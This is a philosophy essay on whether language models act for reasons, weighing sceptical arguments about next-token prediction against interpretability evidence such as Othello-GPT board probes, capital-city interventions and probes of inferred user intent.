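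The alternative is to treat the model as a deterministic machine with a hidden random number, and to keep that number the same in the imagined case. The answer then depends on how the program uses the number. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1, goes down a list of tokens adding up their probabilities, and picks the token that takes the total past that number. If the list is alphabetical, "leave" comes before "take", and about 86% of the draws that gave "take" for rain would have given "leave" for sunshine. If the list starts with the most probable token, all of them would have. Yet nobody could distinguish the two programs by how often each answer comes up. Beckers gives a similar example in which the probability of the imagined answer can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the hidden mechanism.

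It is also odd for an answer to depend on such details. If the program takes its seed from the clock, what the model would have said about sunshine may depend on whether the user asked on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. Beckers therefore leaves the hidden number out. In a nondeterministic causal model, each token is a random variable whose probabilities depend on all the text before it, including the prompt. A different prompt changes what every later token depends on, so the actual draw carries no information about the imagined one. Other researchers include the hidden number and use a sampling method that keeps the imagined answer close to the actual one. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, but sees it as a bias added to the simple semantics.

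This matters for premise 3 because association and causation usually differ when something else influences both of the associated things. Falling air pressure, for example, lowers the barometer and brings the storm. In Beckers's treatment nothing in the model influences the prompt, so there is no common cause. Beckers proves that three quantities are equal: how often an answer follows a prompt, how likely the prompt is to bring it about, and how likely it would have been under that prompt. The three still have different meanings, but a sceptic who has measured the statistical association between a prompt and an answer has also measured a causal effect.

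Beckers does not consider interventions inside a model, and the result does not apply to them. An internal state and the output both depend on the prompt, so a state can correlate with the output without affecting it, as the entropy pattern did. Experimenters have to change a state to find out what it does.

### Word association or content

These arguments do not rule out one version of premise 3. A sceptic can accept that *r* causes the model to answer "take", but claim that it does so because of which words go together, not because of what *r* is about. Perhaps *r* is 1 whenever the text is the sort in which people write "take your umbrella". On ordinary forecasts, such a state would lead to the same advice as one that stood for rain, and switching either to −1 would have the same effect.

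Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes this possibility seriously. Researchers have found, for instance, that a model's internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. The model may be using this resemblance to the colours, or it may be using a resemblance to how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy". In the second case, the match with real colours would be a side effect, because the way people use colour words reflects the colours.

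Williams separates two questions about a match between the arrangement of a model's internal states and something in the world. The first is whether the arrangement affects later processing, which an intervention can show. The second is whether the model succeeds at its task because the arrangement matches that particular thing. For example, distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Those states may well affect what the frog does, but their match with the asteroids does not help explain how it catches flies.

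The second question is hard to answer for a language model because the model's task isn't obvious. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" gets the geography wrong but correctly predicts what people would write.

According to Williams, a model's training determines which of these tasks it has. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. When people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, they reward some answers for being true. So a model trained further on these ratings can have the task of getting things right, whereas a base model's task is only to predict. But even a base model might represent real capitals as a step towards its prediction. To continue a text by somebody who is bad at geography, it could start from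 the right answer and then change it.

The easiest way to tell the difference in the umbrella case is to change the wording. A user might write that the gutters will be overflowing by noon, without using any of the usual words for rain. Or she might write that it will pour all day but that she is staying in bed. A model that relies on which words usually appear near "umbrella" should do badly on both. This test detects crude word association, but trillions of words of training text may well include mentions of overflowing gutters.

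Unfamiliar cases are a harder test. Yetman points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. In a 2022 experiment that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick gave a model 60 examples of colour names paired with numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They then changed the pairings systematically, so that each code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have memorised these pairs, but it scored 36%. It scored 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random.

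This is good evidence against a stored table. It is weaker evidence that the model's states are about colours, because the relations between colours are also reflected in how people use colour words. A program can also generalise to new cases without much contact with the world. In another of Yetman's examples, a translation program given the word "kitty" for the first time groups it with "kitten" because they share pairs of letters, and correctly produces the French *chaton*. Yetman thinks even this program would have representations, but of letters rather than cats.

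The most direct way to test whether a model relies on content or word association is to intervene on its internal states. Williams suggests adjusting these states to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. This only works where the facts and the word statistics disagree. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". In 2023, Chen and colleagues did part of this test. They found that two models got worse at naming a city's country when their internal states were pushed away from the city's true coordinates. But as Williams notes, they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing the word statistics.

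In the umbrella case, an experimenter would switch *r* to sunshine and check the model's other outputs as well as its advice about umbrellas. The model should now also predict that washing will dry outside and that the road will be less slippery. Yetman requires this kind of fit between a state's content and its effects. A person can use a map of Toronto to find her way or to soak up spilled milk, but what the map shows matters only when she is finding her way. If *r* affected the output only in ways unrelated to its content, as when the map soaks up milk, the sceptic would be right about *r*.

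Statistics and content are compatible under all of these tests. For a state to represent something, Yetman requires the two to share mutual information, which is a measure of statistical association. If rain and sunshine are equally likely, a state that always matches the weather carries one bit of information about it, and a state unrelated to the weather carries none. Yetman also requires that the system can use this information and that the state plays a causal part in what the system does. So premise 3 needs a separate argument for the word "only", because calling an association statistical doesn't rule out content.

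### The same question about brains

A sceptic might reply that a computer responds only to numbers, never to content, but the same worry arises about people. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation* gives the example of a woman who puts a bucket over a fire because she believes the water in it is frozen. Her belief seems to cause this because of its content. But on a widely held view, what she is thinking about depends partly on her surroundings. A physical duplicate of her on a planet with a different liquid in place of water would be thinking about that liquid, yet would move her arms in the same way.

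In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien presents the problem as three widely accepted claims that cannot all be true: mental states cause behaviour because of what they represent, the brain's internal properties alone do not determine what those states represent, and the brain causes behaviour because of its internal properties.

Philosophers have offered several replies, some of which also apply to computers. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept for the sake of argument that computations are not sensitive to content, but deny that content is therefore causally irrelevant. They start from the fact that one physical state can carry out several computations. Rescorla, in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, goes further and rejects the common picture of digital computing as the manipulation of meaningless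 symbols. None of these replies is generally accepted.

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an answer that applies to the umbrella case. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip starts the furnace by bending as the room cools until it closes a circuit. The manufacturer connected the strip to the furnace because its bending indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps to explain why it controls the furnace. O'Brien objects that indicating the temperature is not enough, because a strip that warmed and cooled without changing shape would never close the circuit. For O'Brien, the important point is that the strip's curve mirrors the temperature.

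In a language model, training takes the place of the manufacturer. On Dretske's view, it matters whether training connected *r* to "take" because *r* correlated with rain, or only because *r* correlated with the word "rain".

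## Whether training by prediction excludes reasons

On Dretske's view, what a state indicated during training helps explain why that state now controls an output. Sceptics often give training a much larger role, arguing that a model learned only to predict tokens, so prediction explains whatever it writes and we have no use for reasons.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines this argument and others like it. It calls them etiological because they appeal to causal history, either how developers trained a model or how the model computes its outputs. The conclusion may be that reasons are superfluous or that they are excluded.

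### Superfluous or excluded

On the view that reasons are superfluous, a model might have them, but we can fully explain its outputs without them, so the umbrella advice is no evidence of a belief about rain. Others think reasons are excluded because a model lacks something every belief or intention needs, which means reasons could not explain the advice even in principle. Grzankowski and colleagues put Bender and colleagues' argument in the second group, since it relies on the claim that training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

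Showing that reasons are superfluous would remove a ground for believing in them, but it would not show that they are absent. If a cat set off a burglar alarm, the alarm is no evidence of a burglar, but there could still be one in the house. This difference matters because the sceptic's conclusion covers every output. Showing that reasons are superfluous also could not show that they are deviant, because a deviant reason helps to cause the output and a full explanation would have to mention it.

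### Whether the two explanations compete

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an argument that reasons are superfluous must show that the explanation without reasons competes with the explanation by reasons, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. It must also show that the explanation without reasons is the better one.

In the umbrella case, the two explanations might be:

- The model wrote "take" because "take" was the most probable next token.
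- The model wrote "take" because it believed that rain was coming and had the goal of keeping the user dry.

These explanations do not seem to compete. In the simplified model, "take" had a probability of 0.88 because the rain state *r* was 1. Citing the probability does not explain what produced it, and if *r* is a belief about rain, both explanations can be true. Similarly, we explain people's behaviour sometimes by their beliefs and sometimes by their nerve cells.

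A sceptic who argues that a complete physical explanation of a model's behaviour leaves no role for beliefs has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out beliefs in people. The sceptic needs human action to be the normal case from which models deviate.

"Predicting the next token" describes a huge variety of tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and that continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a problem in logic. Predicting the advice that follows a weather forecast may likewise involve working out what someone should do in that weather. A model might also find a shortcut, and knowing the training task does not tell us whether it learned to do that or to work out the answer.

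They do think the explanations plausibly compete when a model reports a conscious experience. If a model writes that it feels cold, we can explain this by its training on text in which people describe their feelings. The difference seems to be in how much each mental state requires. On an account they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state with a content and the right kind of effects, so the states that produce a good prediction might themselves be beliefs. Feeling cold seems to require something more, which a model could lack and still predict sentences about cold people well. So if the chatbot adds that it would hate to see the user get wet, its training data is a good reason to doubt that it feels hatred, but not to doubt that it represents the rain.

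### Which explanation is better

The explanation about prediction is simpler because it does without beliefs and goals. But even if the two explanations competed, simplicity would decide between them only if they were otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that they are not. A model is predicting the next token whatever it writes, so that explanation would have been just as true if the model had told the user to leave her umbrella at home.

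An explanation by beliefs and goals has more implications that could turn out to be false. If the model represents the rain and aims to keep the user dry, it should also advise her to wait ten minutes when the shower is about to pass. Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally puts an object somewhere and Anne moves it while Sally is away. If a model produces the answer that Sally will look where she left it because the model can work out what other people believe, it should do well at quite different tasks that require the same ability.

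*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares two imagined models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why only the baseball model answers well about 1970s pitchers. A sceptic can attribute the difference to the training texts, but that explanation already refers to what each model learned.

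*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which manipulating one variable shifted models' confidence and the length of their explanations. The shifts differed among three models trained in different ways. All three produced their text by next-token prediction, so someone who knew only this could not have predicted the differences.

Explaining a model's behaviour by next-token prediction does not imply that the model will fail when somebody rewords a familiar problem, because next-token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a general ability. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute that implication to a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A sceptic who wants a testable explanation would do better to propose a particular shortcut, such as a stock phrase that follows whenever "forecast" and "rain" occur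 together, and test for it. The test might well find the shortcut in some models on some questions, but knowing that the models learned by prediction would not be enough to show this.

### What could exclude reasons

The sceptic would do better to argue that something excludes reasons, since that argument could cover every output. It needs a condition that all reasons must meet, and evidence that no language model meets it. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently supply both. For example, Bender and colleagues deny that a model represents its reader's state of mind, but a model might learn to do this because it helps to predict what people write or to earn good ratings from them. Language models clearly fail other conditions, but those conditions are disputed. Models have no bodies, for instance, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether a mind needs one.

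The causal theory of action sets no condition on where an agent's beliefs and desires came from, but some theories of content do. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, and its function depends on why evolution kept it. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. It represents such things because toads that had it caught more flies.

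Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that teleosemantic theories don't rule out a machine that never evolved, because training also selects. It keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive. Unlike random mutation, training adjusts weights specifically to lower the error, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter to content. If training kept the rain state because tracking rain improved the model's predictions, then on a teleosemantic theory, training by prediction would have made the state about rain. Even if the state's function was only to track the word "rain", that would not exclude reasons in general.

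### Genes and tokens

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the claim that models only predict tokens with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which Richard Dawkins popularised in the 1970s. On the strict version of that view, natural selection acts only on genes. Selfish genetic elements are a difficulty for this version. They are stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves, and they can disrupt the rest of the genome. To understand this conflict, a biologist has to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on its parts. David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors allows for both. Replicators, such as genes, pass on copies of themselves. Interactors, such as organisms, interact with their environment, and their success or failure determines which replicators spread.

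A language model produces its answer one token at a time, but the answer is also organised into sentences and paragraphs. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that describing the token-by-token process cannot explain this organisation. A model that chose each token by looking only at the one before it would answer questions very badly. Real models do better because attention lets them use what they have learned about the relations among many tokens.

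This is a good objection to explaining an answer token by token, but it should not worry a sceptic who thinks that models work by word association. On this account, the model has learned a network of associations among tokens, which includes grammar but may not include meaning. Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is much the same claim.

Their other argument starts from the fact that a model's computations are all arithmetic. A stricter sceptic could therefore say that a model only does arithmetic and doesn't even predict tokens. We call it a token predictor because developers optimised the arithmetic for predicting tokens. But developers then optimise most models further, for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning these models are more than token predictors.

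Using a thing for some purpose would not be enough to make that what the thing is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to redesign it for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and seem never to have changed the basic product to make it a better lubricant. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that WD-40 is still just a water displacer, and that chatbots are more like Play-Doh. If so, giving advice is part of what a chatbot is for. That isn't enough to give a chatbot reasons, since Play-Doh is for playing with and has no reasons. The argument also leaves out base models.

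### Likelihood as the only reason

A sceptic might grant that a model has a reason for what it writes, but claim that the reason is always the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the hidden token. It would then write "take" because "take" is likely, and the forecast would matter only as evidence that the word is likely.

This suggestion does not help a defender of global deviance. Suppose the model has the goal of producing likely tokens and believes that "take" is likely. If the goal and belief cause it to write "take" because of what they are about, then the model has acted for a reason. All its outputs could be actions, even though none would be an attempt to keep anyone dry.

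The main support for the suggestion is that training selected the model for predicting well. Scott Alexander replies in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring people who survived and reproduced, but someone doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about having children, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy.

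Selection for a result does not entail aiming at it, but it doesn't rule this out either, since plenty of people do want children. There is also less room for the two to differ in a language model, because natural selection works on whole lives, whereas pre-training corrects a model's prediction of every token. The comparison with evolution can therefore refute the claim that a predictor must aim at prediction, but it cannot show what a given model aims at.

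Alexander also describes Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line contains and compare this with the usual line length. It represents these quantities as positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the spirals. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction, yet the internal states the model uses to make the prediction represent lengths, not likelihoods. The example shows that a predictor can represent something other than likelihood, but since these lengths are still properties of text, it does not show that a predictor can represent things outside text, such as rain.

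Predicting well is also different from trying to produce likely tokens. A model with that goal would have a reason to steer every conversation towards reciting the alphabet, where each next letter is almost certain. Pre-training does not favour such steering, because the model has no influence over the text it predicts.

Even if likelihood were the model's goal, the rain could still be among its reasons. Imagine a quiz contestant who has to guess what a weather presenter will say next. She guesses "take an umbrella" because she believes that it is going to rain and that the presenter gives sensible advice. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly say that a model could represent the world as a means to predicting the next word. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's comparison with somebody working out how to get from Prague to Toronto.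 Accurate beliefs help with that task and might also help with predicting tokens. The sceptic can still say that the contestant is not advising anyone, but her beliefs about the weather do affect what she says.

### Learning by acting

People also owe their dispositions to learning and selection. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Alexander concludes that people are predictors in much the same sense as language models. If learning by prediction excluded reasons, people would have none. Goldstein and Levinstein also object that the argument from training would threaten human thought. Even if predictive coding is wrong or incomplete, people are still products of natural selection, which did not select them for having true thoughts about umbrellas.

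The sceptic can answer that people learn by acting on the world. A child who leaves her umbrella at home gets wet, and next time she takes it. In pre-training, a model gives no advice about umbrellas and receives no feedback when someone gets wet.

This is a real difference, though some systems reduce it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that a model connected to tools can take an action and receive the result as part of the text for its next prediction. GeneGPT, a system that lets a model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. But the results only enter the text the model is processing and don't change its weights, so the model is not yet learning as a child does. Post-training a model to succeed at tasks comes closer to how a child learns.

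Contact with the world can also be indirect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a chain in which cats cause people to write about cats, and these texts then shape a model's internal states. People also learn a great deal this way. Somebody who has only read about frostbite has a good reason to pack gloves for Antarctica. The sceptic therefore has to show that having reasons requires some learning by action, not just that people learn by acting and base models do not.

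### Reasons as the best explanation of behaviour

Some philosophers avoid these questions about training by starting from behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition of this view, which is called interpretationism. On this definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The definition doesn't mention training or mechanism, so on this view, learning by prediction cannot count against a model's having beliefs.

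List defends a more cautious version. He draws on Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully and extensively predict in this way is by definition an intentional system. List holds that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that a system is an agent but does not make it one, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

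List also keeps a role for causes. On his account, an intention controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. This condition is close to Bishop's test.

Researchers can measure how well they predict a model's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 outputs on each case, including a probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then tried to account for all 16 with a single number between 0 and 1, which stood for the model's degree of belief.

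The decisions all depended on the same degree of belief. Suppose a bet wins two points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point if not. If the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease is *p*, the expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. If the model is instead told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, it should recommend a test above the same threshold. A model with a stable belief and consistent goals should therefore give matching answers to both.

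Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from some of its outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, they remained accurate for ways of asking and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often required better odds when the same decision was presented as a bet. So supposing that a model has beliefs could have failed to predict its outputs, and for some models it largely did. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that any model believes anything.

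In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) also want researchers to begin with behaviour, but their reason is that an internal state is hard to interpret in isolation, just as nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. If a model has a state that represents rain, it may believe that it will rain, or it may just accept this for the conversation because the user said so. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model responds. Friedman and Duede admit that what researchers learn in one context may not hold in another. They also set aside whether models have mental states, so they do not claim that reasons are whatever explains behaviour best.

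One problem with starting from behaviour is that it attributes beliefs too easily. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) acknowledge that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that the room is colder. List replies that we should call a system a choice-making agent only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical account does, which is not true of a thermostat or a chess computer. But then our judgement of whether a language model is an agent could change as researchers get better at explaining its mechanism. On List's version, only the evidence that the model is an agent would change, whereas on Dennett's definition it is less clear that the model would still be one.

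The more serious problem for the causal theory is that a pattern in behaviour may not show which reason caused a particular action. Larry's trip to the barber fits his wish for a haircut and his wish for cream soda equally well. According to Lederman and Mahowald, interpretationism requires only patterns in behaviour as a whole, and no particular states inside the system. Such patterns might show that Larry has both wishes without showing which one made him go. Similarly, a belief about rain and the goal of helping users might explain what the umbrella shop's chatbot says across thousands of conversations, even if it gave this user its advice only because the shop had told it to recommend umbrellas.

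## Learned world models as beliefs that shape outputs

We would need to know what went on inside Larry to tell which wish led him to go to the barber. Researchers can partly see what goes on inside language models, and in models that learned only by prediction they have found internal states that work much like beliefs. They often call such states a world model if the states' structure matches some part of the world and the language model uses them to produce its outputs.

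A state has to carry information about rain to work like a belief about rain, and when an experimenter alters the state, the output has to change to fit its new content. Similarities between states should also match similarities between the kinds of weather they represent. For example, the states for drizzle and for a downpour might lie closer together than either does to the state for sunshine.

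### The board-game experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" therefore doesn't directly show which discs are now black, and somebody would have to replay the game to find out.

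In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists, made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four that hold discs at the start. The researchers gave it no rules and no information about the board, such as which squares are next to each other. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a second model, trained without any of the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

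They then looked for the board inside the model using a probe, a small separate network trained to predict some fact from another network's internal states. The best probe was wrong about the content of a square only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe, trained on an untrained copy of the model, was wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

An accurate probe shows only that the model's internal states contain enough information to determine the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might in principle recover the past moves from those states and compute the board itself, even if the model never did.

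To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the internal states until the probe gave a different colour for one square, and let the model continue from there. They counted an error whenever the model's top predictions included a move illegal on the altered board or left out a legal one. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions.

They repeated the experiment with boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and found only 0.06 errors per case, compared with 2.59 if the model had ignored the change. This result is the hardest for the sceptic to explain, because the model's predictions closely matched the moves the rules allow on these boards. It cannot have learned which moves usually follow them, since no game in the training data led to them.

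Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the board was easier to read from the internal states than it had seemed. Probes that only take weighted sums of these states classified squares as black, white or empty with about 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when the probes instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues could then change the represented colour of a disc by just adding a vector to the internal states, with 0.10 errors per case.

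This should make us cautious about claiming that a model has no belief on some subject. Someone who had tried only the simple black-and-white probe might have concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board vaguely at best, because they had looked for the wrong categories.

The sceptic can also point to Nanda and colleagues' finding that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. If the model completes the board only after it has the moves, the complete board cannot have produced them. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may have a quicker method that does not need the whole board. But when they altered the model's internal board in these late positions, its predictions still changed to fit, with 0.11 errors per case instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model uses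 several methods in parallel.

An intervention shows that a state can control an output, but it does not always show that the state produces the output without intervention. In an ordinary position late in the game, the model's representation of the board may have no effect on the output, or may only confirm an answer that the model reached in another way.

More recent work suggests that language models other than Othello-GPT also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the layout of the board from the models with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

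Othello is still very different from the weather. Goldstein and Levinstein note that its rules work rather like a grammar, which permits some sequences of moves and forbids others. The text is a list of moves, and it determines everything about the board, but nothing anyone has written about Thursday's weather determines whether it will rain.

### Capitals and the states they belong to

Some experiments on ordinary language models involve facts about the world outside the text. Williams describes one by Merullo and colleagues, who studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the models added a vector to their internal states that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues then added the same vector while the models were processing other prompts. This changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu" in the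 models' outputs.

The same operation worked for many countries, which would not happen if the model were using a list of memorised word pairs. But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only made the right capital more likely without making it the model's answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

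The represented state passes Bishop's test. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, the model gave the answer we would expect from somebody who thought that Dallas was in California. If the model had merely learned that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital", the replacement should have made no difference. If the Texas state had caused the answer in a deviant way, like the climber's nerves, the replacement might have produced nonsense or a random city. The researchers also found signs of a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so here too the belief may be only one of several causes.

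Goldstein and Levinstein also report from the same research that the same internal features became active for the same concepts when the model processed English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the network handled the translation into words. This is evidence against the crudest kind of word association, in which "rain" and *pluie* would each have their own internal state. A sceptic could reply that the shared state reflects similarities in how speakers of the three languages use their words for rain.

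### Whether these states represent anything

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent something, so Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main theories and argue that language models do well on all of them. Informational theories require a state to carry information about its subject, and probes show that some states in language models do. Jerry Fodor also required representations to have causal powers, which interventions can demonstrate, and to combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, as in the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Other theories require a structure that matches what is represented, or the right history of selection.

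One of their examples is a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences produced by a process with hidden states, roughly as unseen weather systems produce a series of wet and dry days. The best way to predict such a sequence is to keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given everything observed so far. The trained models' internal states were arranged in the geometric pattern that this method predicts, even where the pattern was a complicated fractal. They also carried information about the future beyond the next token. So a system that receives only the effects of a process can come to represent the process itself.

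However, a matching structure proves very little by itself, as Williams's example of the frog and the asteroids shows. Place cells in a rat's brain are a better case. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses the connections between these cells to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the rat reaches its goal because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

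Othello-GPT seems to meet this standard. Its task is to predict legal moves, and it succeeds because its internal board matches the real one. When an experimenter alters the internal board, the model predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, even if they are illegal in the actual game. For most other reported matches, such as those between colour words and colours, nobody has shown that the match explains the model's success. Williams argues that each one needs its own test.

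A model could genuinely represent rain without believing that it is raining, just as a novelist can represent a storm without believing in it. Some researchers have claimed that models internally mark statements as true or false, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that others, including Levinstein, think the studies behind this claim are flawed.

The philosopher Grace Helton has suggested another condition, that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. Language models seem to fail this condition because their weights stay fixed after training, but their internal states change as they process new text. If the user says that the forecast has changed to sunshine, the model can represent sunshine for the rest of the conversation. It will usually have lost this update by the next conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people forget things too.

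They also accept that representation comes in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the conditions. They conclude that the evidence for representations in language models is strong, but that it remains open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can predict very well without a coherent picture of its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) showed this with models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, so by the usual standards they had learned the streets.

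Vafa and colleagues used a stricter test, based on a theorem about formal languages. A model that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same junction, and should distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets that could not exist. The models also performed badly on detours.

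In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions departed from Newton's law of gravitation and implied strange laws that differed from one set of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned ways to continue an orbit without learning how gravity produces it.

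Even Othello-GPT may be more complicated than it seemed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues suggesting that the model uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general ones, to get from the board to its moves.

These results defeat a common argument against the sceptic, that such good predictions must come from an accurate model of the world. They give much less support to the claim that a model never has beliefs. Many people who drive to work every day could not draw a correct map of the route, and get lost when the police close a road. They still turn left at the church because they believe that the left turn leads to the bridge. The causal theory requires only that the particular belief exists and causes the behaviour, even if the map around it is flawed.

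Poor coherence limits which beliefs we can attribute to a model. For example, a state that affects advice about umbrellas but not predictions about laundry hung outside may be a belief about something narrower than rain, or only a useful habit.

### Representing what the user wants

A model can also represent something relevant and fail to act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which a user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one version the user is proud of it and wants recognition, while in the other they ask for blunt criticism. Both versions end with the same words, so any difference in the model's internal states at the end must come from what it has taken from the beginning.

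In all six models that Kwon tested, a probe distinguished the two intentions perfectly, even for wordings that were not in its training data. A program that only counted words did no better than chance. The probe was also 87 to 95% accurate when the user never stated the wish and the model had to infer it from context, such as the object being a birthday present for the user's mother or a piece for a professional portfolio.

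But three of the six models often gave feedback to users who wanted only recognition. They respected the wish in 57 to 65% of cases, although the probe could detect it every time. The other three respected it in 82 to 93% of cases. When Kwon pushed the internal states of the first three models along a direction associated with wanting recognition, they respected the wish in 85 to 98% of cases. Kwon also tried random pushes of the same size on two models, where they had less effect.

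The intervention did not cleanly replace one belief with another. The direction that best separated the two groups of messages on average did not change the replies, so Kwon had to search for a different direction at a later layer. In two of the models, the push also suppressed most of the criticism that other users had explicitly asked for. When Kwon repeated the experiment with users who wanted either sympathy or practical help, pushes in random directions worked as well as the learned one.

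Still, probes can detect much more than models act on. Suppose a model congratulates a user who wanted congratulations, and a probe shows that the model represented her wish. We cannot conclude that it congratulated her because of this representation, which might have played no part in its response, like Larry's desire for cream soda.

Another possible explanation for the unwanted feedback is that the model represents what the user wants but gives another goal priority. A friend may know that you want praise for your birdhouse and criticise it anyway because he cares more about your next one. His belief about what you want may still lead him to choose gentler words. Kwon mentions that models may differ in how inclined they are to offer feedback. We cannot tell from experiments on the belief alone whether the model ignores it or is pursuing a different goal.

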